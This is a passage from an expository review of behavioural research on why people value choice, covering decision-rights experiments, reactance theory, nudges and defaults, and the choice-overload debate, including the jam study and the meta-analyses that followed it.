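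Participants might have backed themselves because they knew so little about their partners. Owens and colleagues told some participants how their partner had done on a practice quiz and how hard others had found the question. On average, these participants gave up no less money to back themselves, but when their choices were pooled, the preference for backing themselves almost vanished. Owens and colleagues attribute this to a few participants who repeatedly backed their partners at a cost, but it is hard to be sure because only 26 people received the information.

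The split between overconfidence and control is also uncertain. To reward honest estimates, the experimenters sometimes paid a participant according to her own answer and sometimes by a lottery with known odds. A higher estimate made her more likely to be betting on herself, so someone who enjoys that had a reason to exaggerate. A working-paper version of *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022) estimated from a different experiment that people overstate their beliefs about themselves by 18% for reasons like this. It attributed at least 68% of apparent overconfidence to deliberate exaggeration. If the students in Delaware did the same, some of their apparent overconfidence was a desire for control.

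A participant who bets on her own quiz answer has control in the sense that she relies on her own performance, which is different from picking an option from a menu. Pride may also have influenced her choice. She gains no power over her partner, unlike participants in Bartling, Fehr and Herz's experiments on decision rights, which are the recognised power to make a particular decision oneself.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The Intrinsic Value of Choice*, came closer to the diner's case by letting people either make a simple choice or delegate it. Participants kept the decision more often than was best for their earnings, both when they could win money and when they could lose it. Their beliefs about their own ability didn't explain this. They also seemed to know that it was costing them money, so they probably weren't making a mistake about the money, although they could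 still have been wrong about how much they would enjoy choosing.

People may give up more in order to choose because they overestimate how useful the choice will be. Korting ran an experiment motivated by schemes in which an electricity company can control a household's appliances. Participants valued control at 9–32% more than the decision was worth to them in money, and judging by the reasons they gave, they seemed to overrate the value of keeping their options open. This is consistent with the results hypothesis, because people who misjudge the benefits of a choice may pay too much for it without valuing choice in itself.

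How much people will give up to choose for themselves also depends on the alternative. DeCaro and colleagues had students play a card game under two imaginary managers. One invited them to decide, and the other gave orders and told anyone who disobeyed, "Always do as I say." The students then imagined playing again and picked between job offers from the two managers. When the manager who allowed choice paid $1 less, 64% preferred him. At $2 less, 36% did, and at $8 less, 7% did. But the students had also rated him far higher for making them feel accepted, so they may have given up imaginary pay partly to avoid a rude manager.

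### Whether choosers end up happier

In the card game, DeCaro and colleagues also measured how much choice raised satisfaction, using the same set of payments with and without a choice. Students rated their satisfaction with gains at 8.9 out of 11 when they had chosen and 8.1 when they had not. Choice added only about a quarter of a point for losses, meaning payments below the $5 that the experimenters had called typical. An earlier experiment with a sales game found no reliable difference for losses.

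So choice helped less when things went badly, but it didn't hurt. In *The psychological pleasure and pain of choosing* (Botti and Iyengar, 2004), it did hurt: when the options were unattractive, choosers were less satisfied than non-choosers. The difference may come from what the choosers knew. A student who draws a bad card can blame the deck, but someone who must pick from three dishes she dislikes has to compare their faults and then order one. Botti and Iyengar found that the gap in satisfaction appeared before people had experienced the result, which suggests that choosing itself was the unpleasant part. They could also narrow the gap by intervening while people were deciding.

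Some choices are so bad that most people don't want to make them. In a 1994 study by Beattie and colleagues, which DeCaro and colleagues describe, participants imagined two sick children and only enough bone marrow to save one. 82% preferred to let fate decide which child would die. One child dies either way, but whoever chooses has to live with having done so. *Tragic Choices* (2009), by Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, examines people's emotional responses to medical decisions.

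The freedom to change one's mind can also reduce satisfaction, as it did for the photography students who could swap their prints. Gu found in a doctoral thesis that this depends on the outcome. In four studies, visual cues that suggested closure, the feeling that a decision is closed, made people more satisfied with bad outcomes and less satisfied with good ones. Gu argues that people keep comparing while a decision feels open. A diner may then feel worse about a bad dinner by comparing it with better ones, or better about a good dinner by comparing it with worse ones. People didn't seem to know when closure would help them. If Gu is right, the chance to revise a choice may do little harm to someone who is pleased with it.

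Part of the gap between wanting to choose and being satisfied afterwards comes from what researchers ask. DeCaro and colleagues asked how satisfied people were with their payment, not how much they enjoyed deciding. Shoval and colleagues asked how much people enjoyed the task, and found that they enjoyed it more when they could choose, even though they didn't think choosing had won them anything. A diner may therefore correctly expect to enjoy ordering but wrongly expect to like her dinner more because she ordered it.

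### Choosing from the experimenter's options

In all of these studies, the experimenters picked the images, the card decks and the quiz questions, and no participant could ask for a third image or better odds. People still gave up rewards to choose between two images they had no part in selecting. So people can value a choice within limits set by somebody else enough to give up rewards for it, even when they can't improve the limits and get nothing extra by choosing.

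It doesn't follow that people want no more than this, because the alternative was usually no choice at all. A hospital patient who gives up her dessert to choose between two dinners hasn't shown that she is content with two dinners. To find out, an experimenter could add a third coloured square that lets participants replace the images with ones they chose themselves, and see how much they would give up for it. The freedom hypothesis predicts that some would give up extra even if they expected to end up with the same image, whereas the experience hypothesis predicts that they would give up little, since picking from two images already feels like choosing.

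Voting gives some evidence from outside the laboratory. Most people refuse to give up their voting rights at any price, according to a 1997 study by Güth and Weck-Hannemann that DeCaro and colleagues cite, even though one vote almost never changes a result. Voters also usually choose within limits set by others, because parties nominate the candidates. But people may refuse to sell out of duty or because they believe nobody should sell votes, and they might refuse just as firmly if they disliked every candidate.

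## Objections to interference and steering by other people

When a diner lets a colleague order for her, she gives up the choice and also gives someone else control over what she eats. She might object to either. Students who paid a control premium to bet on their own quiz answers rather than a partner's could also have been avoiding either one. Economists have since tried to find out whether people want options or want to keep others out of their decisions, with conflicting results.

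### Pricing a decision right

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value the power to decide, apart from any better result it brings them. They paired students in Zurich as a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to run a project and can hand that right to the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions, then chooses and pays for an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. In most games, one version pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more.

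In one of the ten games, success pays the principal 220 points under her favourite version and 190 under the agent's. Failure pays 100, and an effort of E costs 0.01 × E² points. The measurement takes four steps:

1. The principal chooses a version and an effort level in case she keeps the right.
2. She names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent run the project. He has already chosen his effort, but she doesn't know it. If it reaches her minimum, he takes over, so she does best to name the level at which she is indifferent between deciding and delegating.
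3. The experimenters turn her answers into two lotteries. One is what she faces if she keeps the right, and the other is what she faces if the agent only just meets her minimum and picks his own favourite version.
4. Later they show her the lotteries from all ten games in random order, without saying where they came from. For each one, she states the smallest sure payment she would accept instead.

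A principal who cares only about her average earnings would choose an effort of 60, which earns her 100 + 0.6 × 120 − 36 = 136 points. She would earn the same by delegating to an agent who chooses an effort of 40, since 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 136, so she should name 40 as her minimum. If she names 60 instead, she is treating a lottery worth 136 points in which she keeps the decision as equal to one worth 154 in which she delegates it, so the decision right is worth 18 points to her.

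Most people also dislike risk, so Bartling and colleagues replaced average earnings with each principal's own prices from the last step:

price of the lottery she keeps + intrinsic value of the decision right = price of the lottery she gets by delegating

Her attitude to risk affects both prices, so it can't by itself explain a gap between them. The same goes for any concern she has about the other person's pay.

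In the 2013 working paper, Bartling and colleagues report that principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher on average. Of the 69 principals, 83% priced them higher and 16% priced them lower. The gap about doubled when the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, so people weren't just paying a small fixed sum for the fun of deciding. But the gap is only 7.1% if we compare the lotteries by average earnings instead of stated prices, so its size depends a good deal on how people price gambles.

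Principals valued the right to decide more when they and the agent wanted similar things, the opposite of what we would expect if they enjoyed getting their way against an opponent. But we can't learn much more about their motives from the experiment, because a principal who delegates both gives up a decision and becomes subject to the agent's, and Bartling and colleagues could only measure the two together.

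### Keeping others out or doing it oneself

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, distinguished three motives by asking whose preferences determine whose result. A person has freedom to the extent that her preferences determine her own result, and power to the extent that they determine someone else's. She experiences interference to the extent that someone else's preferences determine hers. In the simplest version, they measure interference by the mutual information between what the other person wants, t, and what happens to her, o:

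I = the sum over all t and o of p(o, t) × log₂[p(o | t) / p(o)]

This is 0 if the other person's wishes don't affect which result she gets, and 1 if two results are equally likely and those wishes determine which one she gets.

In Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment, students in Cologne played a card game. Player 1 bids for the right to pick one of two cards in a box. One card might pay her 75 points and the other 25, but she learns which only after bidding. If she wins, she takes the 75-point card and pays a fee. If she loses, Player 2 picks a card from another box. He chooses the one that is best for him without seeing what it pays her, so she is equally likely to get 75 or 25. Winning gains her an average of 25 points before the fee. She should bid somewhat more than that if she dislikes risk, and Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated how much more from her later choices between sure payments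 and coin tosses.

People overbid by about 20% of the difference between the good and bad payoffs. To find out why, Neri and Rommeswinkel removed the possible motives. In half the rounds, Player 1's pick made no difference to Player 2's pay, so winning gave her no power over Player 2. In one treatment, Player 1's box held a single card that always paid the higher amount, so winning gave her the good result without any choice. Neither change clearly reduced the overbidding. In the single-card treatment, dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 17 of the 22 people they analysed.

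In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020), Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, who all later worked on the hospital survey, reached a different conclusion. They repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan but varied who would take over if the principal delegated. When a computer replaces the agent, no person can interfere with the principal, and she has power over nobody. When a computer acts for a person who does nothing, she has power over that person but still faces no human interference. The table shows the intrinsic value of the decision right in points, adjusted for differences between participants.

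| Who decides if she delegates | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41 | 19 |
| A computer acting for a passive person | 42 | 31 |
| A computer acting for nobody | 37 | 41 |

If people wanted to keep others out, the right to decide should be worth the most in the top row, where the alternative was a person. In France the rows hardly differ, and in Japan the right was worth about half as much in the top row. Ferreira and colleagues call the value that remains in the bottom row self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision, and it was the only motive with a clearly positive effect in either country. These results count against the freedom hypothesis, which predicts that people mind limits more when a person imposes them.

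The two teams agree that people weren't paying for power. They disagree about what people were paying for partly because of their designs, as each team credits the one motive its experiment never removed. In the card game, Player 2 is always a person, so the evidence for interference comes from comparing the game with the coin-toss questions. Neri and Rommeswinkel admit that other differences between the two could matter. For example, people may bid more boldly in an auction than they tick boxes in a list. In the French and Japanese experiments, the principal always makes her own decision, so "self-reliance" includes whatever remains once other people and power are removed. That could include systematic mistakes, since Ferreira and colleagues describe the task as abstract and demanding.

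Some of the disagreement remains. The single-card players had no decision to carry out but still overpaid, and so did the principals who faced a computer and had nobody to keep out. Perhaps people dislike leaving their results to anything outside themselves, human or not, but Ferreira and colleagues ran extra treatments and found no sign that people wanted to escape chance as such. They suggest that the wish to carry out a decision one has already made may crowd out the wish for independence. This is plausible because their principals chose a project and an effort level before learning who would be in charge, whereas the card players bid before they knew which card they wanted. A direct test would be to replace Player 2 with a computer and check whether the overbidding stops.

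A simpler experiment suggests that people differ and that both motives exist. In *Don't Patronize Me!*, Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019) gave students in Paderborn an easy logic puzzle that looked hard. A second student, who didn't know whether the solver's answer was right, could pay to replace it with the correct one. Solvers learned that they had been right and could then pay 10 cents to insist on their own answer. Paying changed neither the answer nor the bonus, since the solver's answer and the replacement were identical.

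Of the 225 students who solved the puzzle, 49 paid to resist help. Only about 3.5% paid 10 cents for nothing in a comparable question about which coins they wanted, so most of the 49 probably didn't pay by mistake. In the later sessions, those who resisted were willing to pay €2.10 on average, about a quarter of their bonus. About 25% resisted when the would-be helper was going to find out, compared with 14% when he would never know. The 14% seem to have wanted to rely on themselves. The difference suggests that some people also wanted to tell a particular person to stay out of it, though the statistical evidence for this is borderline. The instructions called the help "interfering" and asked people whether they wanted to "resist", which may have encouraged some to do so, but nearly four in five still accepted help they didn't need.

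Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found in nine countries that people who value self-reliance more also have a stronger preference for making their own choices. In a laboratory experiment, Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, linked the value of a decision right to a preference for self-determination, and to a wish for non-interference only when people stood to lose money. If that holds more widely, people may tolerate interference until they have something to lose. *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026) reports that a majority of participants preferred to choose for themselves, but a significant minority were averse to doing so.

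### Losing a freedom one expected to have

In all these experiments, people knew from the start that someone else might decide. But the diner who sees the waiter cross off the fish thought she could order it. The psychologist Jack Brehm developed a theory about cases like hers in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966).

A diner reads the menu and believes she can order the fish. The waiter threatens that freedom if he removes the dish or presses her to order the lamb instead. According to reactance theory, this threat arouses reactance, an unpleasant state that pushes her to get the freedom back. She may insist on the fish, want it more than before, or refuse the lamb because the waiter recommended it. Reactance should be stronger if the freedom matters to her, if she loses several options at once, or if she suspects that further threats will follow.

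In a 1966 study by Brehm and colleagues, students rated four records and were told they would receive one the next day. Some expected to choose it, and others expected the experimenters to assign it. The next day, some students in each group learned that the record they had ranked third was missing from the shipment, and everyone rated the records again. Those who had expected to choose tended to like the missing record more than before, while the others did not. The record was equally scarce for both groups, so scarcity alone can't explain the difference. Nobody had taken the record away on purpose, so anger at a meddler can't explain it either. People can therefore react to losing an option they probably wouldn't have taken, even if no one interfered.

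More recent work supports the theory, though reactance varies a lot between people and situations. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Stephen Rains found that threats to freedom produce a mixture of anger and counter-arguments. In a study of imaginary vaccination decisions by Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm (2016), making one vaccination compulsory angered people who already disliked vaccines and reduced their uptake of a second, voluntary one by 39%. People who had no objection to vaccination showed no such reaction.

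If people feel reactance only over freedoms they expected to have, limits that exist from the start should provoke less of it than limits added later. A limit may therefore be bad even if nobody complains about it.

People seem to resist a restriction while they can still hope to stop it, then find reasons to like it once they can't. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told people about a plan to lower speed limits. Those who were told the change was certain supported it more than a comparison group did, and those who were told it might still not happen supported it less. In later field studies, Laurin found a similar shift around real events. San Franciscans, for example, viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably soon after it took effect than just before. Surveys taken during the argument over a new rule will therefore overstate how much people mind living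 under it, while later surveys may understate what they lost.

### Steering that removes nothing

A waiter can also influence the diner without removing any dish. He might list the lamb first, or bring it unless she asks for something else. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such methods nudges in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or making any option much more expensive. One of the best-known kinds is the default, the option a person gets by doing nothing.

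In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82% stayed donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when there was no default and they had to answer. Defaults can work because changing them takes effort, people read them as advice, or giving up what they already seem to have feels like a loss.

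A default removes no options and prevents nobody from choosing, so it doesn't reduce freedom of choice as defined here. It can still be interference by Neri and Rommeswinkel's measure, because the result depends partly on what the person who set the default wants. If an official is equally likely to want more organ donors or fewer and sets the default accordingly, the measure comes to about 0.13 with Johnson and Goldstein's figures, compared with 1 if the official decided for everyone. The default changes the outcome for roughly four in ten people.

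Other nudges may do far less. In January 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is respectable for a cheap intervention. Within months, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data and estimated an effect of 0.04, so small that the true average could be zero. They argued that journals publish studies of nudges that work, while studies of nudges that fail go unpublished. A comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) supports their argument. Nudges in academic journals raised the share of people doing the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while nudges in the complete records of two American nudge units raised it by only 1.4 points.

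Both averages combine very different interventions, such as reminder letters and automatic enrolment in a pension. The nudge units rarely used defaults, so their average of 1.4 points is weak evidence of how well defaults work. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely and that some nudges might work well. Defaults are probably among the more effective nudges, but their published effects are likely to be exaggerated too.

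People mostly don't object to being nudged. Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein surveyed six European countries in 2016 and found majority support for most of the nudges they described, such as calorie labels. Majorities generally opposed subliminal messages in cinemas and defaults that take money for charity from anyone who doesn't opt out. Support seems to depend on whether people can notice the steering and whom it benefits. But people who approve of a policy in a survey may react differently when they find out that it has just worked on them.

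Patrik Michaelsen and colleagues studied that experience by asking people to make a hotel booking. People whose form already included environmentally friendly extras ended up with more of them than people who had to add the extras themselves. Yet both groups felt about equally autonomous and satisfied with their choices. The experience hypothesis predicts this, since people who can untick a box still feel that they are choosing.

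Defaults mostly keep their effect when people know about them, although reactance theory suggests they should lose it. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical directive for their end-of-life care, with one answer already selected. The default affected their answers even when the experimenters told them about it. In a laboratory experiment with real money, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) set a default contribution to climate protection. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others its purpose, and others both. None of these disclosures clearly weakened the default's effect.

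If people follow a default to save effort or because they take it as advice, disclosure exposes no trick. These experimenters also had respectable aims. The disclosure studies therefore tell us little about what happens when disclosure gives people a reason to distrust the advice. A diner who learns that her waiter earns a bonus on the lamb, for example, may well change her order.

### Accepting an option that someone else singled out

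*The Value of Choice* (Grüner and Rohde, 2022) tested whether people prefer to accept a preselected option or make another choice. The 3,984 participants came from a panel representing the German population. Most chose between three coin tosses. One paid €9 or €11, another €7 or €14, and the riskiest €5 or €17. The experimenters paid 750 randomly drawn participants whatever their chosen coin toss produced.

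Half the participants picked from all the coin tosses at once. The others first chose between a single toss and a group containing the rest, and if they chose the group, they then picked from it. They could see every option from the start, so the second procedure removed no options. If people care only about the options, the single toss should be equally popular under both procedures, but if they enjoy choosing, it should be less popular when taking it means giving up a further choice.

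An option was more popular when it stood alone. The coin toss was chosen by 38% of participants when it stood alone, compared with 24% when it was first in the full list. The middle option gained the most, rising from 20% to 40%. Grüner and Rohde estimated that the average participant would pay a little to avoid the second choice, although about 41% put a positive value on it. The estimates ranged from minus 11% to plus 8% of the payoffs. People who said that working independently was very important to them reacted much like everyone else.

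Impatience doesn't seem to explain the result, which hardly changed when Grüner and Rohde left out the fastest quarter of participants. Carelessness may explain part of it. Someone who clicks at random takes the single option half the time when the alternative is a group of options, but only a third of the time when it is one of three. If a quarter of participants clicked at random, that would account for about 4 of the 14 percentage points. Some participants clearly weren't comparing the options closely. A further group could also pick a coin toss that paid €9 or €14, which pays at least as much as either of the safer coin tosses whichever way the coin lands. When these participants saw all the options at once, 39% still chose one of the two worse coin tosses.

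This result seems to contradict the Zurich experiment, where most people gave up money to keep a decision, but there the agent's decision was final once they delegated. The Germans could reject the option singled out for them without penalty. People may care much more about being able to make the final decision than about picking the option themselves. If so, a diner could resent a colleague who orders for her and still happily take the dish of the day. Grüner and Rohde didn't test how much steering people tolerate when they know who is doing it. They didn't say that anyone recommended the single coin toss, and nobody stood to gain if participants took it.

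## How many options people want and how satisfied they are

Most of the Germans who chose between coin tosses had only three to compare, whereas a typical Western grocery store stocks 285 kinds of cookie and 275 kinds of cereal, according to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*. If comparing options is a burden, a long enough list might leave people worse off than a short one. This effect, called choice overload, can make people less satisfied and less willing to choose. Some experiments find strong choice overload and others find none. In surveys, people complain of too little choice much more often than too much.

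### The jam experiment

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known test in 2000. They set up a tasting table of exotic jams at the entrance of an upscale grocery store, sometimes with six jams and sometimes with 24. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The large display attracted 60% of passing shoppers and the small one 40%. But *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) recounts that 30% of the people who saw six jams used the coupon to buy one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

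Of the 104 people who stopped at the small table, 31 bought jam, compared with 4 of the 145 who stopped at the large one. Among everyone who walked past, about 12% bought a jar at the small table and about 2% at the large one, so even if the large table attracted idle browsers who were never going to buy jam, they can't explain the whole difference.

The coupon was good for every jam of the brand, so shoppers at the small table could also buy jams that weren't displayed there. Iyengar and Lepper changed how many jams people looked at, but not how many they were free to buy.

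In another of their experiments, people chose from either 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but also found it more difficult and frustrating. They liked the chocolate they chose less, rating it 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from 6. When offered payment in either money or a box of chocolates, 48% of the people who had seen 6 chocolates took the box, compared with 12% of those who had seen 30.

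### Why an extra option might hurt

Effort is the most obvious explanation. A menu of sixty dishes takes longer to read than a menu of six, and its best few dishes are likely to be closer in appeal. The diner may also feel more regret, because the second-best dish she gives up is probably better out of sixty than out of six. A long menu may also lead her to expect the perfect dish, so that a merely good one disappoints her. If she has to justify her order to someone, having several similarly good dishes makes that harder. Scheibehenne and colleagues found overload in an earlier experiment when people knew they would have to explain their choice.

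Choice overload may not come from effort alone. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* describes two experiments in which people chose from 6, 12, 16 or 24 options under easier and harder conditions. The easier conditions didn't reduce overload. In one experiment, however, "easier" meant that all the options were attractive, which can give people more to regret.

*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) works out the regret explanation mathematically for someone who wants to minimize her worst possible regret. In a simplified example, one of n identical boxes contains a $10 prize, and each box costs $1 to open. If she opens none, she misses a prize she could have had for $1, so her regret is $9. If she opens boxes until she finds the prize, the worst case is that it's in the last one. She then pays n dollars when she could have paid $1, so her regret is n − 1 dollars.

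With six boxes, her worst regret from searching is 5, which is less than her worst regret of 9 from not searching, so she searches. With twelve, her worst regret from searching is 11, so she doesn't. Someone who cared only about average earnings would still search, since finding the prize worth 10 would take 6.5 boxes on average, at a cost of 1 each. The first person doesn't search because she fears starting in the wrong place. *Pandora's Box Reopened* therefore suggests that a shop can help by recommending an option, which gives people somewhere to start without removing any of the others.

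Some people seem to suffer more than others from comparing options. Psychologists call people who search for the best option maximisers, and those who stop at one that is good enough satisficers. *Too Many Doors, and Too Few* cites a study of graduating students in which the maximisers accepted jobs that paid about 20% more, but they felt worse throughout the search. It is less clear that maximisers are more prone to overload. Scheibehenne and colleagues found four studies that tested this, and none established it.

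### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. Two attempts to repeat the chocolate experiment, one with chocolates and one with jelly beans, also failed to reproduce the original result.

Scheibehenne and colleagues combined all the randomised experiments they could find, published or not, for a total of 63 comparisons and 5,036 participants. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. They expressed each result in standard deviations, counting it as positive if the larger set made people less satisfied or less likely to choose. The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so there was essentially no effect overall.

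The individual results ranged from about −1.9 to 1.2, a spread that chance alone is unlikely to explain. The −1.9 comes from a study of how many jelly beans people ate, so it shows a benefit of variety only if eating more is better. When Scheibehenne and colleagues dropped the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero and most of the unexplained variation disappeared. They also found signs of publication bias, since results in journals were about 0.27 more favourable to overload than unpublished ones.

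Five years later, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and named four conditions that make overload more likely:

- **Choice set complexity.** The options are hard to compare, for example because each has many features and none is clearly best.
- **Decision task difficulty.** The situation makes choosing harder, as when people have little time.
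- **Preference uncertainty.** People don't know what they want, often because the products are unfamiliar.
- **Decision goal.** People mainly want to get the decision over with as little effort as possible.

Experiments in the earlier meta-analysis show how much the first three conditions can matter. In each row of the table, the researchers compared a small set with a large one, and a positive number means overload.

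| Options | Easier condition | Effect | Harder condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 30 pencils | One feature listed | −0.12 | Six features listed | 0.81 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |
| 4 or 16 chocolates | People had an ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 | People had no ideal in mind | 0.72 |

These experiments were small, and each of the two time-pressure results comes from only 21 people, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the experiments show how large effects in opposite directions can average out to very little.

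The fourth condition is the least settled. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, interpret it as whether people are buying or just browsing, and expect the number of options to matter less to browsers. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, give nearly the opposite example, a shopper who is more prone to overload because she isn't committed to buying. Both could be right, since someone browsing for fun doesn't mind a long list, while someone only half interested may give up when she sees it.

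The two meta-analyses reached different conclusions partly because they addressed different questions. Scheibehenne and colleagues calculated the average effect across the available experiments, while Chernev and colleagues found a significant effect once they took the four conditions into account. Both teams agree that people who already know what they want benefit from more options, but they disagree about how predictable overload is. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no set of conditions that reliably produced it, and pointed out that many experiments with unfamiliar, uncategorised products had shown no overload.

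Neither average shows how often overload happens in ordinary life, because researchers choose the experimental conditions. They usually pick exotic products so that participants can't simply take their favourite. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that when real shops cut the number of products, sales sometimes rose but in many cases fell or stayed the same. The UCLA Anderson Review describes 2024 research on online recommendations in which the researchers advise retailers to be cautious about recommending more products at once.

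### A peak that moves

Zhang and Xu tried to explain such scattered results. They assumed that satisfaction might follow an inverted U, rising with the number of options up to a peak and then falling. Conditions such as time pressure could make this curve steeper or flatter, or move its peak to a larger or smaller number of options.

Suppose Ann is happiest with 8 options and Ben with 20, and each is less happy the further the number is from their ideal. If an experiment compares 6 options with 16, Ann prefers 6 and Ben prefers 16. If it compares 1 with 3, both prefer 3, and if it compares 40 with 50, both prefer 40. So if people's ideal numbers differ, results should vary most when experiments compare numbers of options around those ideals. If conditions only made the curve of satisfaction against number of options steeper or flatter, results should vary least around the ideal, because every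 curve is nearly flat at its top. Zhang and Xu prove that if more options were always better, or always worse, variation in results would not peak at middling numbers of options, at least for the family of curves they considered.

Zhang and Xu then sorted the results collected by Chernev and colleagues by the average of the two set sizes in each experiment. The standard deviation of the effects was 0.25 when the average was around 5, rose to 1.74 at around 12, and fell to about 0.5 at around 19. Even after they corrected for how far apart the two set sizes were, results varied most when the average was between 10 and 12. They conclude that choice overload is real and that the number of options at which it starts varies considerably with the person and the situation.

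This cleverly explains why both sides kept finding what they expected. But experiments often used pairs such as 6 and 24 or 6 and 30, which average 15 and 18, so the bulge may depend on relatively few studies, although Zhang and Xu found that leaving out any single study made no notable difference. The method also assumes that people prefer two options to one. That may not always be true, since the students in Rennes valued pairs of websites slightly less than the better site alone.

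The result also doesn't mean that a menu should have 10 to 12 dishes. Zhang and Xu also looked at an online experiment in which 611 people chose a chocolate from a shopping page that showed between 12 and 72. Satisfaction was highest somewhere between 24 and 50 chocolates, although conventional tests found no effect of the number. The peak, if it exists, may have been at such a high number because people scrolling through a page can easily ignore most of the chocolates.

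### Newer tests

Dean and colleagues argue that the usual experiment is too weak to detect most overload. About 12% of the people who passed the six-jam table bought a jar. If each jam had the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper, 24 jams should have sold to

1 − 0.88⁴ = 0.40, or 40%.

Researchers normally report overload only if the larger set sells less than the smaller one. If 40% of shoppers were expected to buy from a display of 24 jams and only 20% did, researchers would not report overload unless the smaller display had sold to more than 20%. The 40% forecast assumes that a shopper's tastes for different jams are independent, which makes it too high, because someone who dislikes jam dislikes all 24. But even with a lower forecast, a larger display could sell less than expected without selling less than the smaller one.

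To get around this, Dean and colleagues compared one large set with many small ones drawn from it. The options were sums written out in words, so comparing them took arithmetic. Subjects chose from all 12 sums or from a set of one or two, and could always take a default instead. On average, they took the default less often with all 12 sums, so the usual comparison would have found no overload. But for 15 of the 78 small sets, they took the default significantly less often than with all 12. People who pick what they like best wouldn't do this, because the full set contains everything in the small one. Signs of overload appeared with as few as two sums and the default.

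Dean and colleagues designed the task to cause overload, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem is. People who would rather take a default than do arithmetic may also be making a sensible trade between effort and money. Their behaviour fits the results hypothesis if the effort of choosing counts as part of the result.

A recent preregistered experiment found the opposite of choice overload in a setting where overload seemed likely. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025) offered 652 people, mostly young and all able to read Chinese, either 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises, with the option to decline. Compared with people offered a single exercise, those offered several had three to four times higher odds of practising one and were more satisfied with their decision, by 0.24 standard deviations with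 4 options and 0.36 with 16.

Yeung and colleagues found what they call tentative evidence that anxious participants felt they had improved more when they had 16 exercises to choose from, perhaps because they needed relief and a longer list was more likely to include something that helped. They had predicted the opposite, because anxiety leaves less attention for comparing options. On average, participants did better with a choice. Yeung and colleagues had thought that some might prefer to be told what to do, since they describe Chinese culture as encouraging deference to authority. Sixteen options is not many, so the experiment doesn't rule out overload with a hundred.

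### Too little choice

In overload experiments, researchers decide in advance what counts as a lot of options. Elena Reutskaja and colleagues instead asked people to estimate how many options they had, say how many they would ideally have, and rate their satisfaction. They surveyed 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, asking about each of six kinds of choice: soft drinks, cars, homes, doctors, jobs and education. The team included Iyengar and Barry Schwartz, whose 2004 book *The Paradox of Choice* did much to popularise the idea of overload.

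*Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, the researchers' summary of the results in Behavioral Scientist, reports that people had fewer options than they wanted 51% of the time, which the researchers call choice deprivation. People had more than they wanted 14% of the time and the right number 35% of the time. Russians and Indians reported too much choice only 6% and 5% of the time. Too much choice was common only in the United States, and mainly for homes and soft drinks.

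Having fewer options than one wanted was also associated with more dissatisfaction than having more. The difference was especially large for American patients, whose satisfaction could fall six times as much when they had too few doctors to choose from as when they had too many. Having too few options was associated with dissatisfaction in all six countries, but in Japan and China, people with more options than they wanted were sometimes no less satisfied.

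These findings are consistent with the laboratory results. If satisfaction peaks at a certain number of options, the jam experiment may have offered people more than that number, while most patients looking for a doctor never have that many. The findings are also consistent with a Morning Consult survey of 3,758 American adults in June 2025. Between three and four in ten of those who had struggled to decide on a purchase blamed too many options. That figure leaves out everyone who found the decision easy, and it covers shopping in the country where Reutskaja and colleagues found the most overload.

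Reports of too little choice are harder to interpret. A woman who can choose between two doctors but says she wants five may value wider choice for its own sake, or she may just want a better doctor and think that five would include one. The results hypothesis can explain only the second motive. Her dissatisfaction might also come before her wish for more choice, since being unhappy with her doctor would give her a reason to want other options.

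The numbers are rough, because few people know how many cars or jobs are open to them, and some may count options they can't afford. By the survey's definition, a person who estimates that she has nine options and wants ten is deprived, although she may hardly notice. People may also ask for more options out of habit, and the chocolate experiment suggests that they can enjoy choosing from a long list and then be less satisfied with what they pick. Self-reports can also understate deprivation. A villager who has only ever had one employer may say that one is enough, and she would be counted as having exactly the choice she wants.

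### Feeling free across countries

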